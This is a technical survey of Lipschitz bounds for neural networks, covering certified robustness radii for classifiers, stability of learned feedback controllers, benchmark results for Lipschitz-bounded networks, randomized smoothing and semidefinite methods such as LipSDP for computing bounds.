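# Lipschitz bounds as certificates of robustness and closed-loop stability for learned controllers

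## Lipschitz constants, feedback loops and stability

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes. If the bound is 5, changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.05, whatever the starting input. Machine-learning researchers use these bounds because a neural network has too many possible inputs to check one at a time, and a bound covers them all.

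Researchers use a Lipschitz bound as a certificate, meaning a computed quantity that can be used with a theorem to guarantee a property without testing every case. In a classifier, a network that assigns an input such as an image to one of several classes, the bound guarantees that sufficiently small changes to the input cannot change the predicted class. The goal for a controller, a network that steers a machine from moment to moment, is to guarantee that the machine settles down. Proving this takes more than the bound, because the controller's output affects its later input in a way that depends on the machine.

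### The Lipschitz constant

Take f(x) = tanh(3x), a network with a single neuron: it multiplies the input by 3 and squashes the result into the range between −1 and 1. Draw a straight line between any two points of the graph. The line is never steeper than 3, and for points close to zero its slope comes as near to 3 as one likes. So the Lipschitz constant of f is 3. In general it is the smallest L for which

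‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

The double bars denote a norm, which is a measure of length, and the constant depends on the norm used. For example, the function that adds up the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image has a constant of 28 if an alteration is measured by its Euclidean length. The constant is 784 if the alteration is measured by the largest change to any one pixel, since all the pixels can change together, and 1 if it is measured by the sum of the absolute changes. A bound is therefore meaningful only if its norms are specified. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) include both the input norm and the output norm in the symbol for the constant. Lengths here are Euclidean unless the text names another norm.

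For a differentiable function on a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm that the derivative reaches or approaches. For example, the derivative of tanh(3x) peaks at 3 when x = 0, so the function's Lipschitz constant is 3. When input and output are vectors, the derivative is a matrix, and the relevant norm is its spectral norm. This is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A linear layer has the same derivative everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix.

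Lipschitz bounds multiply under composition. If f stretches a difference by at most 2 and g by at most 3, then f followed by g stretches it by at most 6. A network is a chain of layers, so the product of the layers' constants bounds the constant of the whole network. But this bound can be far too large. If one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, each has spectral norm 10 and the product is 100. The two layers together return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

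### Constants, bounds and estimates

Luo and colleagues report that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. In practice, people usually work with a proven upper bound, a lower estimate, or both.

Any number above the true Lipschitz constant is a valid bound. For example, earlier papers gave a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many networks apply after a linear layer. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant is 1/4. Guarantees based on the old figure remain correct, but they are four times weaker than necessary for each layer that uses a sigmoid.

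Searching for a bad pair of inputs gives a lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) use gradient ascent to look for the input and small perturbation that give the largest ratio of output change to input change. The true constant lies between that ratio and the proven upper bound. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) similarly brackets the constant, using a finite sample of data for the lower bound and the product of the layers' constants for the upper bound. The lower bound cannot support a guarantee because the true constant may be much larger. For example, tanh(3x) has a Lipschitz constant of 3, but its slope between the points 0.5 and 1 is only 0.18.

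The global Lipschitz constant discussed so far covers all inputs. A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs of inputs inside a stated region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) bounds the local constant on a ball around a chosen input. The function tanh(3x) is nearly flat on the interval from 1 to 2, and its local constant there is 0.03, a hundredth of the global one. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) also notes that global constants can be much looser than local ones. Some functions have no global constant. Dot-product self-attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind language models, gets steeper without limit as its inputs grow, but it has a finite local constant on every ball. Using a local constant also requires showing that the inputs never leave the region.

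### Plant, policy and closed loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. The policy, here also called the neural controller, is the function that turns observations of the plant into actions. Connect the two, so that each acts on the other, and the result is the closed loop. The simplest plant has one number for its state:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t)

Here x might be the angle by which a balanced pole leans, and u the push that the policy applies. Let a = 1.2 and b = 1. With no push, the lean grows by 20% at every step. With the policy u = −0.5x, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.7x(t), and a lean of 1 shrinks to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. With u = −2.5x, the factor is −1.3, so the pole overshoots to the other side and leans further each time. For this plant, a linear policy u = kx brings the lean to zero over time exactly when k lies between −2.2 and −0.2.

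Reinforcement learning runs the policy, collects a reward at each step, and adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected sum of rewards, instead of solving for k. It usually multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than one, so rewards far in the future count for little. In the pendulum task that Barbara and colleagues study, the reward at each step is minus a weighted sum of the squared angle, the squared speed and the squared torque, with no term for stability. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the performance metric need not be related to the stability condition, and *Stability analysis of discrete-time finite-horizon discounted optimal control* reports that research on discounted costs mostly studies optimality and largely ignores stability.

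An optimal policy can leave the closed loop unstable even when the cost penalizes a falling pole. For the scalar plant, with a cost of x² + 10u² per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the optimal policy is about u = −0.144x, and the closed loop multiplies the lean by 1.056 at every step. The discount shrinks future costs faster than the growing lean increases them, so the total stays finite, and pushing harder would raise it. With no discounting, the optimal policy multiplies the lean by 0.71 at every step, and the pole comes upright.

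*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for continuous-time systems, that the policy becomes myopic and has no long-term guarantee if the discount is too steep. In *Discounted LQR*, De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) give a worse case, a two-state plant that is stable without control. For discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12, the optimal policy makes it unstable. Better training would not help, because these policies are already exactly optimal.

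### What "stable" can mean

An equilibrium is a state that the loop stays in once it gets there, such as x = 0 above. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, call it asymptotically stable when the state's distance from it after k steps stays below a bound that depends only on the starting distance and k. The bound must be small for small starting distances, so a state that starts close stays close. It must also fall to zero as k grows, so the state converges to the equilibrium.

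Often the loop converges only from some starting states, and the set of those states is called the region of attraction. For example, because motors have limits, the policy might apply u = −x while the lean is at most 1 in either direction, and a constant force of 1 against the lean beyond that. Near zero, the loop multiplies the lean by 0.2 at each step, so the lean shrinks quickly. From a lean of 4, the next values are 3.8 and 3.56, and the pole recovers. From a lean of 6, the next value is 6.2, and the pole never recovers. The region of attraction is the interval between −5 and 5.

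Finite L2 gain is defined in terms of signals, without reference to equilibria. Jin and Lavaei use "energy" to mean the square root of the sum, over all time, of a signal's squared size. The gain is the worst-case ratio of output energy to input energy. If the loop with factor 0.7 starts at rest and a disturbance w(t) is added to it, the gain from w to x is 1/(1 − 0.7), about 3.3.

Finite gain and asymptotic stability can each hold without the other. The loop with the limited motor is asymptotically stable at zero, but a single kick of size 6 makes it diverge, so an input with finite energy produces an output with infinite energy. Conversely, suppose a well-behaved loop is given an extra state that grows by a fifth at every step, that no input affects and that does not appear in the output. The gain remains finite even though the extra state grows without bound. Jin and Lavaei note that the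 two properties coincide for linear systems in which the inputs can reach every state and the outputs reveal every state.

### Linear matrix inequalities

With one state, a glance at the factor settles the matter. Two states are already harder. Suppose the closed loop is

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + 2 x₂(t),  x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t).

Every trajectory dies out. A single step, however, can lengthen the state by a factor of 2.12, the spectral norm of the matrix, so length is the wrong thing to watch. The standard remedy is a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state that decreases along every trajectory. Try V = x₁² + p x₂² with p still to choose. One step changes V by

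−0.75 x₁² + 2 x₁x₂ + (4 − 0.75p) x₂².

V can increase when p = 1, which makes V the squared length of the state, but when p = 8 it decreases at every nonzero state, which proves stability.

The unknown p enters that expression linearly, which makes the search easy. The expression corresponds to a symmetric matrix, which is negative definite when the expression is below zero for every nonzero vector. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (Caverly and Forbes, 2019, revised 2026) gives the equivalent test that the matrix's largest eigenvalue be negative. A linear matrix inequality, or LMI, requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive or negative definite. *Algebraic Conditions for Stability in Runge-Kutta Methods* (2024) uses a looser version in which the matrix need only be semidefinite, so zero is also allowed.

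If two choices of the unknowns satisfy an LMI, so does every weighted average of them, because an average of negative numbers is negative. The solutions therefore form a convex set. Semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation, can search this set without getting stuck at a local optimum, even with many unknowns. Much of the work on neural controllers consists of rewriting stability questions as LMIs.

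### Certificates and passed tests

A test for stability is sound if every loop that passes it is stable. A sound test is conservative if it also rejects some stable loops, so failing a conservative test is no evidence of instability. For the scalar plant, suppose the policy outputs zero at zero and has Lipschitz constant L. Then the next state is at most |a| + |b|L times as large as the present one, so |a| + |b|L < 1 is a sound test. The small-gain condition is the corresponding test for far more general loops. The scalar test is very conservative. For the policy u = −0.5x, it gives a factor of 1.7, although the true factor is 0.7, because it ignores that the policy pushes the state back toward zero.

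The discounted problems give a measure of how much such tests can lose. Let V be the total discounted cost that the optimal policy runs up from a given state. It equals the cost of the present step plus γ times the V of the next state. Rearranging,

V(next) − V(now) = [(1 − γ) V(now) − step cost] / γ.

V is a Lyapunov function if the step cost exceeds (1 − γ)V everywhere except at the equilibrium. A cruder test replaces the actual step cost with the smallest that any action could give, so it doesn't require knowing the optimal policy.

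| Example | Test | Discount factors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gaitsgory and colleagues | cheapest step cost | 0.846 to 1 |
| | actual step cost | 0.334 to 1 |
| | exact answer, from eigenvalues | 0.312 to 1 |
| de Brusse and colleagues | actual step cost | 0.97 to 1 |
| | their relaxed condition | 0.30 to 1 |
| | exact answer | below 0.02 or above 0.12 |

In the table, the test on the actual step cost is nearly exact for one plant but rejects most of the stable cases for the other. How conservative a test is depends on the plant as well as the test, so a good result on one plant is weak evidence that the test will work well on another.

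A successful simulation does not prove that a controller is robust or that its closed loop is stable. Barbara and colleagues trained two kinds of pendulum policy, one with no limit on its Lipschitz constant and one with a proven bound of 4. Their total rewards were nearly equal in normal operation, −153 and −157, but with a delay of 0.1 seconds in the loop, only the bounded policy could hold the pendulum upright. That success is also only a simulation result, because the bound is proven for the network and the experiment included no proof that the loop is stable.

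### One flip, or a loop that settles

A classifier acts once. When its input changes, its scores change by at most the Lipschitz bound times the size of the input change, and the prediction stays the same as long as the score change is too small to overturn the winning score's lead. Dividing that lead by a suitable multiple of the Lipschitz bound gives the certified radius, so a smaller bound always gives a larger radius for the same lead. This argument requires no knowledge of the outside world.

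In a feedback loop, the network repeatedly responds to the effects of its own earlier actions, so whether a disturbance dies out depends on the plant as well as the policy. A Lipschitz bound on the policy can therefore prove stability only when combined with facts about the plant. For example, a policy that never pushes has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no perturbation of its input can change its output, but with a = 1.2 the pole falls over. The policy u = −0.5x has a larger Lipschitz constant, 0.5, yet it keeps the pole upright.

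## The certified radius of a Lipschitz classifier

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Write F(x) for the vector of scores at the input x. The classification margin M(x) is the highest score minus the second highest. If L is a Lipschitz bound on F in the Euclidean norm, then no perturbation shorter than

r(x) = M(x) / (√2 L)

can change the predicted class. The length r(x) is the certified radius. It costs one run of the network, because L belongs to the network as a whole and needs computing only once.

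### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a perturbation δ changes the winning class's score by a and the score of some rival class by b. The winner's lead over that rival changes by a − b, and for any two numbers

|a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²).

The square root on the right is at most the length of the whole change in F, since a and b are two of its components. That length is at most L‖δ‖, so the lead shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. If ‖δ‖ is below r(x), this bound is less than M(x), and since the lead was at least M(x), it stays positive. The same holds for every rival, so the prediction doesn't change. The proof doesn't depend on what the scores mean, so the theorem also covers a policy that picks the highest-scoring of several actions.

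The factor √2 comes from the most efficient way to close a gap between two scores, which is to lower the higher score and raise the other by the same amount. If the score vector moves a distance of 1, each score can change by about 0.71, which closes the gap by about 1.41. Lowering only the higher score would close it by 1. No smaller factor works for every network, as shown by a network with a single input x and scores Lx/√2 and −Lx/√2. Its Lipschitz constant is L and its margin at a positive x is √2 Lx, so the certified radius is x, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary at zero.

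The factor of √2 disappears if L bounds the margin rather than the score vector, and the two cases are easy to confuse. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, summarize the earlier result as the margin divided by L, which overstates the radius by 41% if L bounds the score vector.

For any p-norm, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz-bounded networks, gives the denominator as 2^(1/q) L, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and inputs and scores are measured in the same norm. If the norm is the largest absolute change to any one component (p = ∞), the factor multiplying L is 2, because the top score can fall and another score can rise, each by the full amount the bound allows. If the norm is the sum of the absolute changes (p = 1), the factor is 1, because the two changes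 together can't exceed that amount.

### Why a large margin proves nothing by itself

Suppose the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.2, so the margin is 0.8. The certified radius is then 0.57 if L = 1 and 0.057 if L = 10. Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the margin to 8 but also multiply L by 10, so the radius would not change.

Computing the radius from probabilities requires the same care. Many classifiers convert scores to probabilities with the softmax function. In a two-class network, softmax turns scores of 2.0 and 1.2 into probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, where earlier work had used 1. If the scores have L = 1, the probabilities give a radius of 0.54, close to the 0.57 from the scores. The older constant would give 0.27.

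Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on the image, but its prediction changes after a move of about 0.07 in the worst direction. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, although by the formula its margin is only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's. The 1-Lipschitz network's advantage may be larger than these figures suggest, because its nearest decision boundary could be farther away than the certified radius, while the ResNet is known to have a boundary at about 0.07.

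Even the tightest possible Lipschitz bound could not give the ResNet-56 a useful certificate on this image. The network's margin falls by about 146 per unit of distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 100, and no valid certified radius can exceed 0.07. In practice the radius would be far smaller, since numerical Lipschitz bounds on standard pretrained networks are so loose that Zhang and colleagues call them vacuous. A useful radius therefore requires training a network whose proven Lipschitz bound is small.

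A Lipschitz bound certifies robustness only if it is proven. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add random noise to training images and penalize the network whenever its output changes too much. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their best model keeps about 52.9% accuracy under an attack that makes almost all the predictions of unconstrained models wrong. But sampling can miss the worst pair of inputs, so they describe this robustness as empirical and not certified. They also prove a generalization of the theorem. If a network with local constant L feeds a second classifier that tolerates changes of size ε at that point, the combination tolerates input changes of size ε/L. The second classifier doesn't have to compare scores, and theirs instead picks the nearest of several stored prototypes.

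The certified radius is usually shorter than the true distance to the boundary, because the calculation treats the margin as falling at the maximum rate the whole way. Brau and colleagues describe "signed distance classifiers", two-class networks whose single score rises by exactly one unit for every unit of distance from the boundary, so that the certified radius equals the true distance.

Brau and colleagues trace the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that imperceptible changes to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They also bounded how much each layer could amplify a change and found the bounds very large. In 2017 Hein and Andriushchenko derived a guaranteed radius from the gradient of the difference between two scores. The largest norm of this gradient is at most √2 times the Lipschitz constant, so this radius can be larger than the one computed from that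 constant, but it requires a separate bound for each pair of classes. In 2018 Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama put the margin and the Lipschitz bound into the training loss, and most later work does some version of this.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a radius ε is the fraction of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Misclassified inputs don't count, however large their radius. Suppose a network classifies eight of ten test images correctly, and five of those eight have a certified radius of at least 0.14. Its ordinary accuracy, which researchers call clean accuracy, is 80%, and its certified accuracy at 0.14 is 50%.

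Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy under the worst possible attack of a given size. Its accuracy under any particular attack of that size is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might exist.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, does little to enlarge margins in a Lipschitz-bounded network, so researchers use alternatives such as the hinge loss, max(0, √2 Lε − M), where M is now the correct class's score minus the best other score. With L = 1 and a target radius ε of 0.5, the required margin is 0.71. A margin of 0.8 gives zero loss, a margin of 0.3 gives 0.41, and a wrong answer with a margin of −0.2 gives 0.91.

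A smoother method subtracts the required margin from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy. For scores of 2.0 and 1.2, ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of 0.37. Subtracting 0.71 from the 2.0 nearly ties the classes and raises the loss to 0.65, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Prach and Lampert added a temperature, a number that divides the scores first. Raising it improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. The GloRo loss adds an extra class meaning "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 Lε. An input is certified at radius ε exactly when the predicted class scores higher than this extra class.

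Training cannot enlarge every margin indefinitely, because the certified radii of two images with different predictions can't add up to more than the distance between the images. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical version of this limit by proving a lower bound on the average margin loss. The bound rises as the network becomes less able to fit arbitrary labels, and a small Lipschitz constant limits that ability.

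Their remedy is a loss that fades for images whose margin is already large, leaving the network's limited capacity for the others. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added reward for every increase in margin, and 0.284 with the fading loss. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, changing only the loss of an earlier network raised certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 16.9% to 18.7% and slightly raised clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, the new loss lowered certified accuracy at that radius from 43.0% to 42.5% for their own larger network, while raising it at smaller radii.

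### Current results

The best deterministic results on these benchmarks come from BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, and from the network that *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales to two billion parameters. Both use layers that preserve length, so the product of the layers' constants stays at 1 and is not a loose bound. Radii are Euclidean distances with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and accuracies are percentages.

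| Data | Network | Generated images in training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 |
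| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported |

The best network depends on the radius. AOL, an older design, reaches 49.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 without generated images, well above both newer networks, but its clean accuracy is lower, at 71.6%.

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by 3% at a radius of 36/255. It leads BRONet by 3.6 points when BRONet is trained without generated images and by 0.5 points when BRONet is trained with them, but LipNeXt is more than twenty times as large. The gain is clearer at a radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy and an earlier network, LiResNet, reached 14.2%. That LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 41.0%.

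Larger networks still do better on ImageNet. In tests on 400 of its classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has a small training set, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and address it by training on extra images generated by a diffusion model.

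More training data raises certified accuracy, with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points. The BRONet results suggest that generated images help less. Lai and colleagues added 4 million of them to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which is more than six doublings. Certified accuracy rose by 7.7 points at radius 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255, or between one and two points per doubling. Either synthetic images improve accuracy less than real ones, or the gain per doubling shrinks as the training set grows.

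### Constant, but is it correct?

A certificate proves that the prediction is constant within the radius, but the prediction may still be wrong. The extreme case is again a function that ignores its input, which Khan and colleagues note is useless for prediction. On a ten-class test with equally common classes, it would have a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius. This is why researchers report certified accuracy instead of the average radius. But computing certified accuracy requires correct labels, so it describes performance on a test set. For a new image, the user learns the radius but not whether the prediction is right.

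The radius is still useful at that point, because the user can refuse to act on an input whose radius is too small. Suppose an attacker changes a prediction by moving an image by at most ε. The original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different prediction, so the altered image's certified radius cannot exceed ε. Refusing every input with a radius of ε or less therefore stops every such attack.

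This approach also rejects unaltered inputs. Zhang and colleagues tried it on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using a local estimate of the Lipschitz constant because the global bound was useless. At ε = 0.5, one of their detectors rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. When the network was trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, the detector rejected 32.2% of unaltered images and still caught at least 99% of the attacks. Using an estimate also weakens the guarantee. On the ordinary network, their detectors rejected every attack they tested, but only 62% to 82% of the attacks met the condition under which the theorem guarantees rejection.

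### One norm at a time

A Euclidean certificate covers only changes with a small Euclidean length, and many harmless changes are long. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Raising each by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, produces a change of length 0.22, which exceeds the radius of 36/255, or 0.14, at which most papers report their best figures. Shifting a detailed image sideways by one pixel usually produces a much longer change.

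The theorem needs only a distance between inputs and a bound on how fast the scores change with that distance, so it isn't limited to images or Euclidean length. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that certifies text classifiers this way, using the number of edits needed to turn one text into another as the distance. Each new distance requires its own Lipschitz bound, though, and a network trained for a large certified radius in one norm may have a small one in another.

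### Are Lipschitz-bounded networks too weak?

ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. In 2018 Huster and colleagues argued that a Lipschitz limit makes ReLU networks too weak to represent even simple functions. The absolute value |x|, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the layer that produces x and −x and the layer that adds the results each have spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. To bring the product down to 1, this network has to output |x|/2 instead, which halves every margin that depends on the output.

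The GroupSort activation function, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced in 2019, removes the problem by sorting its inputs in small groups. A GroupSort network can compute |x| exactly by mapping x to x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting them so that the larger comes first, subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2. Each linear layer has spectral norm 1. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with limited weights can approximate any Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses the largest component of an input as its norm and does not immediately extend to the Euclidean norm.

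A network can keep ReLU and avoid the obstacle by using residual layers, which add a correction to their own input. For example, the residual layer x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. In 2025 Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. This answers the objection for functions with a single output, which is enough for a two-class classifier. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet proved the result for several outputs, which a ten-class network needs. The theorem also does not establish how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights.

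Limiting the Lipschitz constant does not by itself reduce accuracy, because dividing all the scores of an L-Lipschitz network by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. Accuracy drops when a network is trained for a large radius, as the two ImageNet versions of LipNeXt illustrate. Both have two billion parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 1. The one trained for a radius of 36/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and the one trained for a radius of 1 has 41.0%.

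### Randomized smoothing is also a Lipschitz argument

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without limiting its weights. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on every copy, and predicts the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that this prediction has a certified radius.

The reason is that moving the input moves the cloud of noisy copies. Two clouds whose centres are close together overlap almost completely, so the vote shares can't differ much, however erratic the underlying classifier is. The exact statement uses Ψ⁻¹, the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Ψ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Ψ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84. If p(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of x receives a given class, then Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. The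 difference between two such scores has a constant of at most 2/σ. Dividing the margin by this gives the radius

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading classes. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the radius is 0.42. The factor is 2 and not √2 because the bound applies to each score separately, so the winner can fall and the rival can rise at the full rate together.

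Smoothing works with any classifier, including transformers, whose attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer whose Lipschitz certificates reach radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The smoothed scores are certain to be Lipschitz, but nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly for a deep network. The method estimates them from a finite sample, so the certificate can be wrong. Hu and colleagues report that users of the method typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, which takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, and that most evaluations therefore cover at most 1,000 images. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs one run per image and has no sampling error.

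The number of samples also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the user can conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.993, at a 0.1% risk of error, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same class, the radius is 3.81σ, so a hundred times the computation increases it by about half.

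## Computing and enforcing a Lipschitz bound on a neural network

The product of the layers' spectral norms is quick to compute, but this bound is often too large to be useful. Researchers therefore either compute a tighter bound for a trained network or restrict the layers during training to keep the bound small.

### Why the product is loose

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers can overestimate the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. One example is a network that multiplies its first input by 10, applies ReLU to both inputs, and then multiplies the second by 10. Its weight matrices are diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10), each with spectral norm 10, and ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product bound is 100. But each input is multiplied by 10 only once, so the true constant is 10. The product would be exact only if both layers stretched most in the same direction,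 and here the directions are perpendicular.

The identity block computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The layer that turns x into the pair (x, −x) has norm √2, and so does the layer that subtracts, which makes the product bound 2. The two layers' directions of greatest stretch match perfectly, so the looseness comes from ReLU. Only one of the two neurons is active for any nonzero x, but the product bound allows for both being active at once. Ten identity blocks in a row still return x, while the product bound grows to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A certified radius computed from that bound would be 1/1,024 of the radius computed from the true constant.

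### Why exact computation is hard

A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where the same neurons are active. Its derivative there is the product of the weight matrices, with the inactive neurons' rows set to zero. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this product over all activation patterns that some input produces. A network with 100 hidden neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰.

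The search is hard even in a network with one hidden layer and one output, where each active neuron adds a fixed vector to the gradient. Finding the set of vectors with the longest sum is NP-hard, even ignoring whether any input activates exactly those neurons. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the constant is NP-hard. They also proposed a greedy search for a good activation pattern, but Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the result may be below the true constant, so it can't support a certificate.

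Some algorithms compute a network's Lipschitz constant exactly. In 2020 Jordan and Dimakis wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists this method and later ones based on branch and bound, and describes them all as exponential-time algorithms.

One could ignore which activation patterns occur and let every neuron's slope vary freely between 0 and 1. Barbara and colleagues write the Lipschitz constant as the largest norm of the derivative over all such slopes. This gives 2 for the identity block, whose true constant is 1, so in general it is an upper bound. Computing this bound is still NP-hard, but the problem can be relaxed into a convex one.

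### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues' method, LipSDP, replaces each activation function with an inequality that the function always satisfies, and then derives a Lipschitz bound from the inequalities alone. Suppose a neuron's input changes by d and its output by e. Between any two points, the slope of ReLU or tanh is at least 0 and at most 1. So e lies between 0 and d, and

e(d − e) ≥ 0.

If the slope instead lies between α and β, the inequality is (e − αd)(βd − e) ≥ 0. This is a quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of a component satisfies.

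Now take a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₀ and W₁. When the input changes by δ, the inputs of the hidden neurons change by d = W₀δ, their outputs by some e, and the network's output by W₁e. The biases cancel. If ‖W₁e‖² ≤ ρ‖δ‖² for every pair of inputs, then √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. To prove this, give neuron i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and look for values that satisfy

‖W₁e‖² − ρ‖δ‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ eᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ) ≤ 0 for all vectors δ and e.

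In the actual network the sum is never negative, so the first two terms together can't be positive, which is the bound.

The inequality must hold for all δ and e, even combinations the network never produces. This is stronger than necessary, but it makes the condition easy to check. The left side is a quadratic form in δ and e whose matrix has blocks −ρI and W₀ᵀT in the first row and TW₀ and W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T in the second, where T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The bound holds if this matrix is negative semidefinite. Since ρ and the multipliers enter the matrix linearly, this condition is a linear matrix inequality, and semidefinite programming can find the smallest ρ that satisfies it. A deeper network adds one sum of multiplier terms for each hidden layer.

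For the diagonal network the condition splits into one inequality per neuron:

ρ ≥ 100λ₁² / (2λ₁ − 1) and ρ ≥ λ₂² / (2λ₂ − 100).

The right sides are smallest at λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 100, where both equal 100. So ρ = 100 and the bound is 10, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. With a single multiplier for the whole layer instead of separate ones, the best bound is 50.5.

LipSDP still returns 2 for the identity block. The constraints are e₁(δ − e₁) ≥ 0 and e₂(−δ − e₂) ≥ 0. The values e₁ = δ and e₂ = −δ satisfy both and change the output by 2δ, so no choice of multipliers can rule them out. These values require both neurons to have slope 1 at the same time, which never happens. The constraints allow it because they treat the two slopes as independent. Ten blocks give a bound of 1,024, as before.

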